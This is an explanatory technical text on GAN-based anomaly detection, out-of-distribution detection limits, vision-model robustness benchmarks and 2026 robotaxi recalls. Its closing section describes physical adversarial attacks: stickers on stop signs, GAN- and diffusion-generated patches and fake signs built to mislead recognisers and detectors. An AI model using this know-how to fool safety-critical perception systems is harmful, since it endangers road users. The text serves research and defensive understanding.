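A trained generator has no built-in way to go from an image back to a noise vector, so AnoGAN searches for one. Given a new patch $x$, it draws a random vector $z$, generates $G(z)$, and measures the mismatch:

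$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (1-\lambda)\sum|x-G(z)| + \lambda\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|$$

The first sum compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares their features $f$, the values in an intermediate layer of the discriminator, and has a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. AnoGAN adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping both networks fixed. The mismatch that remains after 500 steps is the anomaly score.

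The test used 8,192 patches from ten healthy cases and ten with fluid in the retina. A patch counted as abnormal if experts had marked at least one of its pixels as fluid. The table compares AnoGAN with three alternatives. AUC is the probability that a random abnormal patch scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Abnormal patches detected | Normal patches accepted |
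|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 73% | 89% |
| Same search, with the discriminator's output instead of its features | 0.88 | 76% | 85% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 | 70% | 67% |
| Discriminator's output alone, no search | 0.72 | 51% | 90% |

The discriminator's features added little, and Schlegl and colleagues attribute most of the performance to the pixel difference. AnoGAN also flagged small bright lesions that the experts had not annotated. The test would count these as false alarms, so the actual false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower than the one in the table.

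### Replacing the search with an encoder

The search is slow because each of its 500 steps runs the generator forwards and then backwards. (Defense-GAN, a defence against adversarial inputs, uses a similar search.) *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a faster successor, Efficient-GAN, which trains an encoder to compute a suitable noise vector directly from the image. Schlegl's group took the same approach in f-AnoGAN in 2019, training a GAN and then an encoder on healthy images. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) retrained f-AnoGAN's generator and discriminator with a different loss and improved its results on two datasets.

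If an encoder maps an unusual but healthy image to a poor noise vector, the score will be high even though the generator could have matched the image. A search can also end at a poor match, and because it starts from a random vector, the same image may score differently on two runs.

### Rare normal inputs and abnormal inputs that match

A high score means only that the system failed to match the image, which can also happen with a normal image. Mode dropping makes this most likely for rare content. Suppose cyclists appear in 0.5% of normal frames, the generator never draws them, and engineers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal frames. Cyclists could then cause half of all false alarms, and the car might hand control back to the driver at almost every cyclist. A higher threshold would prevent this, but the system would then miss any abnormal frame that scored no higher than a cyclist.

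The opposite failure occurs when the generator reproduces the abnormality. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, so abnormal details can survive in its output. Schlegl and colleagues found that their autoencoder tended to adapt too well to abnormal patches, which is consistent with its low AUC. *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024), which proposes a monitor for image classifiers, says the generator must reproduce inputs the classifier can handle and fail to reproduce the rest. But training only on normal images gives a GAN no abnormal examples to learn to fail on. A generator that produces more varied images would raise fewer false alarms over cyclists, but it might also match more of the frames that should raise an alarm.

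Summing the differences can also hide small abnormalities. If pixel values range from −1 to 1, a 25-pixel lesion that differs from the generated image by 0.5 per pixel adds 12.5 to the pixel difference. An average mismatch of 0.01 over all 4,096 pixels adds about 41. The lesion might still stand out in a map of the differences, but someone would need a rule for deciding which spots matter.

### What the discriminator's output measures

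Using the discriminator's output directly would avoid the search, but even an ideal discriminator only compares how common an image is in the real data and in one particular generator's output, which does not give the probability that the image is familiar. If the generator produces both a common scene and one a thousand times rarer at the right rates, both score 0.5, while a cyclist in the real data that it never produces gets the highest possible score. For a frame unlike both the real and the generated images, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. It is therefore unsurprising that the discriminator alone detected only about half of the abnormal patches, as the table shows.

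*Uncertainty-of-Information-Driven GAN (UoI GAN)* (Basak, Swamidurai and Raglin, 2026) proposes giving the discriminator a second output for its uncertainty. It is a concept paper without experiments, and it acknowledges that the new signal may not correspond to a formal measure of uncertainty. The discriminator would still train only on real and generated images, so both outputs would be equally untested on truly unusual inputs.

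### Why no detector works against everything

A detector that examines one input at a time and flags it according to a score $\phi(x)$ cannot detect every kind of unusual input, even if it knows the distribution $P$ of normal inputs exactly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for any such detector there is another distribution $Q$ whose inputs it flags exactly as often as normal ones, whatever the threshold, so it does no better than guessing at telling $Q$ from $P$.

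The theorem's one technical condition is that, for some range of scores that occurs with positive probability under $P$, different normal images share the same score. Most practical detectors should meet this condition, because a single number can hardly distinguish every possible image. The proof keeps the distribution of scores the same but changes which images receive each score.

For example, a faulty camera might replay yesterday's footage. Each frame is normal, and the scores have almost the same distribution as yesterday, so a detector that looks at single frames will flag hardly more of them than usual. Comparing the footage with the car's steering would reveal the fault immediately. The theorem also covers clearly abnormal images, such as scans with lesions that happen to score the same as healthy tissue.

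This limit applies when $Q$ can be anything. A detector may still work well against a particular kind of unusual input, but engineers have to decide which kinds matter.

Researchers disagree about how much better models of normal images would help. Some generative models, unlike GANs, compute a likelihood for each image. Several that were trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error. They argue that a perfect model would give a house number a likelihood of zero, because none would appear in the animal and vehicle collection however large it grew.

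*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that likelihood is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unusual depends on $p(x\mid\text{unusual})/p(x)$, and a model of normal images supplies only the denominator. In the paper's example, normal inputs are numbers with mean 0, unusual ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct model of normal inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger numbers as more unusual, which gives the best possible AUC, 0.92.

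Zhang and colleagues derive the same effect and agree that it occurs when normal and unusual inputs overlap. The dispute is about whether these inputs overlap in practice. House numbers and animals probably don't, but light fog gradually becomes dense fog, so any boundary between normal and unusual fog is somewhat arbitrary.

### Learning from normal examples alone

A real detector also has to learn what is normal from a limited set of examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a method can approach the best achievable error as its training set grows, whatever unusual inputs it later receives. If normal and unusual inputs may overlap in any way, no method can do this for any non-trivial set of detectors. If they never overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can do it only when the number of possible inputs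 is finite. The set of 64-by-64-pixel grey patches with 256 brightness levels is technically finite, but it contains about $10^{9864}$ patches.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between normal and unusual inputs does not make detection learnable in general, but show that it is learnable if the two are always more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart. A detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unusual input, and its false alarms become rarer with more training examples. If the normal region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Detection can also be learnable without the fixed gap if the probability densities are smooth.

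The number of examples needed could still be impractical. If normal images vary in $k$ independent ways, each over a range of ten times $\tau$, covering them takes very roughly $10^k$ examples, which is a thousand for $k=3$ and $10^{20}$ for $k=20$.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the data have convenient properties like these. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues offer some support in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They cite an AUC above 0.995 for a leading detector that separated small photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers. They then trained GANs to make images that looked similar to the training images but did not clearly belong to any training class. Leading detectors did consistently worse on these images.

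### Using the recogniser's own uncertainty

Engineers can also flag unusual inputs without a generator, by checking whether the recogniser is unsure how to label them. Li and colleagues tested this with 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed more than 60% of unusual images on average.

A classifier's uncertainty concerns which label is right, not whether any label is, so it can be unsure about a normal photograph with several objects and confident about a striped texture. Distances between the classifier's internal features can also fail to reveal unusual inputs. A classifier can be trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and a feature-distance score separated dogs from these training classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

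Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest model tested, a detector trained on both normal and unusual images still had an error (1 minus AUC) of more than 5% on a hard benchmark. Training the recogniser to be unsure about a collection of unusual images improved detection on most benchmarks of unfamiliar classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. That loss matters in fog, where a car still needs to recognise pedestrians and a warning that the image is unusual is a poor substitute.

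### Monitors for generators and classifiers

A monitor can also check the inputs to a GAN. *Safeguarding Generative AI Applications in Preclinical Imaging through Hybrid Anomaly Detection* (Binda, Paneta and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors for two commercial mouse-imaging tools. One generates an X-ray from a photograph, and an early version often produced misaligned X-rays for unfamiliar types of mouse or for test objects. The other uses a three-dimensional GAN to estimate radiation doses from flat scans.

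One monitor computes simple statistics of each image, such as its median brightness and variance, and flags combinations that would be rare in the training data. The other converts images into feature vectors with CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, then finds the main directions in which the training images vary. It flags images that those directions describe poorly. Neither monitor uses a GAN, but the second follows the same principle as AnoGAN, with a simple projection in place of the generator. Binda and colleagues say that the monitors made the tools more reliable, but report no detection or false-alarm rates.

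In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) suggest reconstructing a scan several times from different subsets of its measurements and treating large differences between the reconstructions as a sign of distribution shift. If the reconstructions differ that much, the operator can take more measurements.

Their test used simulated X-ray scans of handwritten digits and a reconstruction network trained only on zeros. The network was not a GAN. They scanned ten examples of each digit ten times, with new random measurements for each scan. The reconstructions of zeros varied least, and the difference was clearest with only 11 viewing angles, when the network had to rely most on what it had learned. Zeros might be easier to reconstruct consistently whatever the network was trained on, and testing a second network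 trained on a different digit would help rule this out. The test also simulated new measurements for each scan, whereas the proposed monitor would have to divide up the measurements from a single scan.

Kim and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that their method would miss an unusual feature that does not affect the measurements. It could also wrongly flag a normal image that was noisier than the training data. Reconstructions can agree and still be wrong, since a network that removes the same lesion every time would produce consistent results.

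The monitor in *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* is instead meant to detect inputs that the classifier would get wrong, whatever the reason. It adapts an idea from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, in which a system runs a function and its inverse and checks that the results agree. Here the classifier turns an image into features and a label, and a generator turns these back into an image. A separate network receives the original image, the features and the regenerated image, and predicts whether to trust the classifier.

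That network's examples of failure included images from other datasets, altered photographs and adversarial inputs. Engineers therefore choose which kinds of unusual input the network learns to detect, and it may not recognise others. Li and colleagues found this problem when they gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class for unusual objects, trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines.

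### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a factory photographs a million parts, of which 1 in 10,000 is defective. Its detector catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good parts. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 defective parts but also flags 9,999 good ones, so only about 1 alarm in 106 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 good part in 10,500.

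AUC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common abnormal images are. *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* notes that a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, is preferable when one class is much rarer than the other. But precision measured in a test depends on the share of test images that are abnormal. AnoGAN's precision was 88%, and its other results imply that about half of the test patches were abnormal. If 1 patch in 10,000 were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 1,470 would be real.

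A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If two detectors each had the factory detector's error rates and a part was flagged only when both raised an alarm, they would catch 90% of the defects, and nearly half of the flagged parts would be defective. Checking the next frame from the same camera would usually help much less, because a cyclist who triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next.

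## Detectors and classifiers on unusual natural inputs

A system that flags an image as unusual still has to recognise what is in it, and many recognisers that do well on their test sets do much worse in fog or in an unfamiliar city. The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a recogniser can score well by using cues that work only in that collection.

### Cues that hold only in the training data

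Suppose a recogniser has to tell cyclists from pedestrians, and the two are equally common. In the training images, the background (cycle lane or pavement) matches the label 95% of the time. The person's outline, which is often small or blurred, gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its log-odds:

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \;\;\text{} \qquad \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20 \;\;\text{(outline)}$$

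When the outline and the background fit different labels, the background has more weight. A perfectly trained recogniser therefore always chooses the label that fits the background, and it is right 95% of the time, both in training and on a test set from the same streets. In a city without cycle lanes, where the background matches the label only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, although a recogniser using only the outline would still be right 90% of the time.

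Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. More photographs of the same streets would not remove it, and neither would images from a GAN that had learned those streets perfectly, because the GAN would also put cyclists in cycle lanes 95% of the time. Engineers need images in which the background and the label vary independently. They can get these by photographing other places or by choosing where to place the objects, as Xu and colleagues did with their cut-ins.

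Classifiers can also use texture as a shortcut. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When a standard network's answer matched one of the two objects, it matched the texture more than three-quarters of the time, whereas people's answers nearly always matched the shape.

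A recogniser can also fail on familiar things in a new combination, such as a fire engine half hidden by smoke. Fifty kinds of object, 20 backgrounds, 10 kinds of light and 8 viewpoints give 80,000 combinations. A collection of 200,000 photographs could show every object and every background thousands of times and still lack many of these combinations, because most of the photographs show the common ones.

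### Why confidence stays high

Most classifiers compute a score $s_k$ for each class and turn the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model's confidence is its largest $p_k$. The model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels it assigns with 90% confidence are right. A model can be well calibrated on one population of images but not on another. The table continues the cyclist example.

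| Background and outline | Confidence | Labels right, familiar streets | Labels right, new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99.4% | 99.4% | 90% |
| Disagree | 68% | 68% | 10% |

On the familiar streets, the confidence matches the accuracy exactly. In the new city, it still averages 84%, although only half the labels are correct. The confidence depends on how reliable each cue was in training, and a single image contains no information about whether that reliability has changed.

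Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. Here, fitting the constant on held-out images from the familiar streets would leave the scores unchanged. Even a constant fitted to the new city could not make confidence match accuracy in the second row, because with two classes the confidence in the chosen label never falls below 50%.

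A car might hand over control whenever the recogniser's confidence is below 90%. On the familiar streets, the recogniser would then keep 86% of the images and get 0.6% of those wrong. In the new city, it would keep 50% and get 10% of those wrong, about 17 times the error rate the engineers had measured. The operator could at least see handovers rise from 14% to 50% without labelling any images.

A classifier can also assign high confidence to an image because it is far from the training data. Networks built from linear layers and rectifiers behave linearly over large regions, so the gap between two class scores can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data. With two classes, softmax turns a gap of 2 into 88% confidence and a gap of 6 into 99.8%, even if no training image resembles the input. Softmax confidences also always add up to 100% over the known classes, so no probability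 is left for "none of these".

### Damaging the images on purpose

The simplest way to test a recogniser outside its training distribution is to damage its test images with software. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark, takes the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, which cover 1,000 categories, and applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Researchers still use it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, includes it in an evaluation of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

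Each corrupted image has a clean original, so testers can compare a model's results image by image, which gives more information than comparing the two overall scores. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) studies this kind of comparison. Suppose a model labels 80% of clean images and 70% of foggy copies correctly. The fog may have made 10% of the labels wrong and corrected none, or it may have made 30% wrong and, by luck, corrected another 20%. Accuracy drops 10 points either way, but in the second case the labels change on half of all images, so a planner that relied on them would receive far more erratic input.

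Paired tests can even work without labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) sets up such a test for CLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained vision models, on photographs of objects, food and indoor scenes. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the features $u$ of an image and the features $u'$ of a perturbed copy, made for instance by JPEG compression:

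$$\cos(u,u') = \frac{u\cdot u'}{\|u\|\,\|u'\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.99 means the features have turned by about 8 degrees. That is enough to change the label of an image whose features lie 3 degrees from the boundary between two classes, but not one whose features lie 20 degrees away. These tests therefore measure how far the features move, but testers still need labels to find out whether the movement causes errors. The paper uses labels in its later experiments.

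Fog added by software, like generated snow, changes the weather in an image but not the traffic. Developers also know which corruptions are tested and can train on similar ones. A good score is then weaker evidence of how a model handles image damage that nobody thought to simulate.

### New viewpoints and new photographs

For ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, people photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The background is therefore a weak clue to the label. Recognisers that had done well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet.

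Models can lose accuracy even on ordinary new photographs. ImageNet-V2, a test set collected in 2019, followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, but existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* describes three collections that depart further from the original. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches, ImageNet-R of artistic and other non-photographic versions of the objects, and ImageNet-A of natural photographs that are especially hard for ImageNet-trained models.

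Scores on ImageNet-A can be misleading because the dataset contains only photographs that one particular network labelled wrongly. Suppose that this network and a second one each mislabel 20% of all images, and that their errors are independent. The second network would label 80% of the selected photographs correctly, and the first would label none correctly. This would look like a large gain in robustness, although the two networks are equally accurate overall.

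*CLIMP* (2026) reports results on all four collections and a fifth, ImageNet-O. It replaces the usual transformer in CLIP-style models with Mamba, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence. The best version labelled 35.2% of the images correctly on average, about two percentage points more than the best transformer in the comparison. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 64.3% of the images.

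The results only partly support the paper's claim that a network's architecture can matter more for robustness than the amount of training data. The Mamba models led on ImageNet-V2 and on sketches, but the transformer was ahead by one or two points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The most striking gain was on ImageNet-O, a set of images that belong to none of the thousand ImageNet categories, meant to test whether a detector would flag them. Because these images have no correct ImageNet label, an average that includes accuracy on them is hard to interpret.

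### How far large pretrained models have closed the gap

*CLIMP* compares architectures, and its figures are far below what the largest models achieve. OpenAI's 2021 results for CLIP showed how much broad training could improve accuracy. The table compares CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet, and with DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025. Its figures are the percentages of correct labels that the developers reported, rounded.

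| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76 | 33 | 25 |
| CLIP (2021) | 76 | 72 | 60 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 88 | 79 | 71 |

CLIP and ResNet-101 were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on sketches CLIP lost 16 points and ResNet-101 lost 51. DINOv3 scored higher on all three tests but still lost 17 points between photographs and sketches. The ObjectNet gap looks smaller partly because that test uses only the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet, so there are fewer wrong labels to choose from. The last two rows are not directly comparable because Meta trained a simple classifier on ImageNet labels on top of DINOv3, whereas CLIP received only the names of the categories.

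It is also doubtful how much of this is robustness to unfamiliar images. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, which must have included many drawings, so a sketch that was out of distribution for ResNet-101 probably wasn't for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much better models do on shifted images than their accuracy on familiar images would predict. CLIP-style models had a large advantage when only ImageNet counted as familiar, but the advantage shrank when the comparison also included test images resembling the models' own training data.

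A wider training distribution helps in practice, though mainly in conditions that many people have photographed. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that combine vision and language, warns that strong models may still degrade sharply on medical images, charts, and photographs with unusual lighting or viewpoints. It also describes tests in which moving an object to the other side of the scene or swapping two colours should change the model's answer but often doesn't. These models are also sensitive to how a question is worded, which current benchmarks rarely vary.

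All the ImageNet collections also use one label per picture, usually for a large object near the centre, whereas a car has to find many small objects. Even the best of Loiseau and colleagues' segmentation networks did poorly at night. The networks were trained only on European street scenes, so broader training would probably help, but the ImageNet scores above can't show by how much.

### Robotaxis on flooded, closed and smoky roads

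Companies that recall vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Reports filed in 2026 describe how driverless taxis behaved in conditions their developers had not fully prepared them for. A taxi that fails to recognise a hazard has made a perception error, but one that recognises the hazard and responds badly has made a planning error, which better perception might not have prevented.

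The recall reports on floodwater, construction zones and smoke leave the field for the cause of the defect blank, and none identifies a type of model. NHTSA's letters acknowledging two of the recalls, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), list the component only as self-driving software. Press accounts of the later November filings do not mention a model type either. The cases are therefore evidence about learned driving systems in general and do not show that a GAN contributed to any of the failures.

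The floodwater recall looks like a planning error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The taxi detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo taxis similarly stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing.

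Even so, the boundary between recognition and planning failures is less clear than the filing suggests. Suppose that driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as stopping for no reason. The planner should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds about 1%. If the true chance were 20% but the recogniser estimated 0.5%, the planner would follow this rule correctly and still drive into the flood. The filing does not include the system's estimate, so an overconfident recogniser could have contributed.

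Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from roads that were likely to flood, using weather-related controls and map changes. In May, two more of its vehicles stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities, as the Dallas Observer reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Such restrictions depend on predicting where the water will be, which is difficult in a sudden storm.

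In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says that its cars might drive at speed through freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, which is a perception error. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, but Waymo does not say in the filing which error was to blame.

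Seven cars making the same mistake on one day also shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same places, so a second car offers little protection against the first one's mistake. The shared software also explains the count of 3,871, which is the number of vehicles running it and does not measure how often the fault occurred.

According to the amended filing of 2 July, the remedy improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. This last change helps even if the car fails to recognize the zone at the entrance, because it has more chances to detect it once inside. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

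The clearest perception failure involved smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which the robotaxi company Zoox filed on 16 July for 105 vehicles, states that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June, an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked with cones. It then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. The late braking suggests that the car detected a problem only at close range. Zoox found no similar events and had updated its software by 15 July, but a single event provides very little evidence of how often a larger fleet would encounter such a scene.

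Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again in November. Three entered a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It said they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department also noted that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country.

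Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 4,488 vehicles, apparently for each recall. For the first, he cites eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. He also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim is compatible with the closed-lane incidents, since a crash rate averages over all driving and closed lanes make up very little of it.

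The second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the incident, citing the filing. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The taxi had recognised the signal, so the failure was in how the system handled the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A more accurate recogniser would not have helped if the system treated the hidden officer as gone.

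Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, but it was still working on the closed-lane remedy when it announced the recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The article also reports that NHTSA began a new inquiry into the school-bus problem because most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix. California will lift the freeway ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

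## Adversarial inputs in the physical world

Smoke and floodwater can mislead a robotaxi by accident, but an attacker can do it deliberately with something much less conspicuous, such as a few stickers on a road sign. The attacker can use a recogniser's own calculations to design the stickers.

When a network trains, the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same calculation gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and change the pixels to increase the error. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a recogniser $h$ and a loss $\ell$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

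$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Under this constraint, no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score $s = w\cdot x + b$ for an image $x$ and labels it a stop sign if the score is positive. If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the most harmful change moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$.

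A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and the attacker can change each value by one brightness level, or 1/255. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but together they lower it by 5.9. A score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence in a stop sign, becomes −2.9, or about 95% confidence that the image shows something else. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.015, because most of its effects cancel out. A recogniser can therefore cope well with sensor noise but fail when an attacker chooses a change that is no larger.

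Deep networks are only roughly linear, so attackers change the input in many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as in the attack on GFPGAN.

This requires white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can design the change on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target, or query the target repeatedly and observe how its outputs change. Carmakers keep their software closed, so most attacks on production cars would have to be black-box.

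### From pixels to printed objects

An attacker at the roadside can change the surface of an object but not the camera's pixels. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this causes. Distance, angle and light keep changing, the attacker does not control the background, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very faint changes.

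Distance alone can blur away the fine detail in a printed pattern. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a 76 cm stop sign as 152 pixels wide from 5 m away but only 19 pixels wide from 40 m, where the sign covers one sixty-fourth of the area in the image.

The attacker therefore looks for a change that works on average over many views:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(h(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

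Here $t$ is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains only printable changes to the object itself. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that making a patch printable and robust always weakens the attack. Physical attacks usually compensate with clearly visible changes in a small area.

The best-known example is the stop-sign experiment that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a network they had trained on American signs would label it as a 45 mph speed limit. The network did so in all the stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a phone video, filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph. Without the stickers, it labelled the sign correctly in every frame. Against a second network, a similar attack succeeded in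 80% of stationary photographs and 87.5% of video frames.

The researchers had full access to both networks and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With rougher, partly random crops, the two networks output the attack's intended speed limit in 70% and 60% of cases on average, respectively, and gave a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%.

Other researchers doubted that such results would carry over to more realistic systems. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera rather than on the object, recounts several rounds of this dispute. One reply to the stop-sign work, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), was about detectors, which have to find the sign in a full image as well as classify it. Eykholt's group then extended its attack to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial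 Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the perception system of one commercial car. These results showed that physical attacks were possible, but a result from one car is little evidence of how often they would work on others.

### Generating natural-looking patches

A patch optimised pixel by pixel usually looks like a patch of garish noise. Attackers can make it less suspicious by using a GAN that has learned to generate natural images. They keep the generator $G$ fixed and search for a noise vector $z$ whose image hides a person when printed on clothing:

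$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[c\big(t(x, G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $t(x,G(z))$ is a photograph of a person wearing the patch under random conditions, and $c$ is the detector's highest confidence that the photograph shows a person. AnoGAN also searches for a noise vector, but to match an image rather than to mislead a detector.

The generator also makes black-box attacks easier, because the attacker can search over its noise vector instead of the patch's pixels. A 160 by 160 pixel patch has 76,800 colour values, whereas a noise vector often has only a few hundred numbers. Lapid et al. (*Patch of Invisibility*, 2023) used this smaller search space to attack detectors without access to their gradients. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) describes the method as an evolution strategy, which repeatedly tries variations of the vector and uses the detector's responses to choose the next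 ones.

Using a generator also restricts the attacker, because the most effective patch may be one that the generator cannot produce. But Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, found that patches from a pretrained GAN looked realistic and worked about as well as conventional ones against the detector YOLOv3. Mode dropping also limits the range of patches, and *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model instead to get more varied and realistic ones.

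*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model to make images that a recogniser mistakes for traffic signs but most people do not. In digital tests on eight detectors, the attack's fake stop signs succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. An older attack that optimised individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for but at most 20.4% on the others.

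Natural-looking images rarely caused detector errors unless a detector's output guided their creation. When Ma and colleagues removed this guidance from their method, the success rate fell to 0.9%. The images looked only moderately natural. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the images showed a real stop sign, and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

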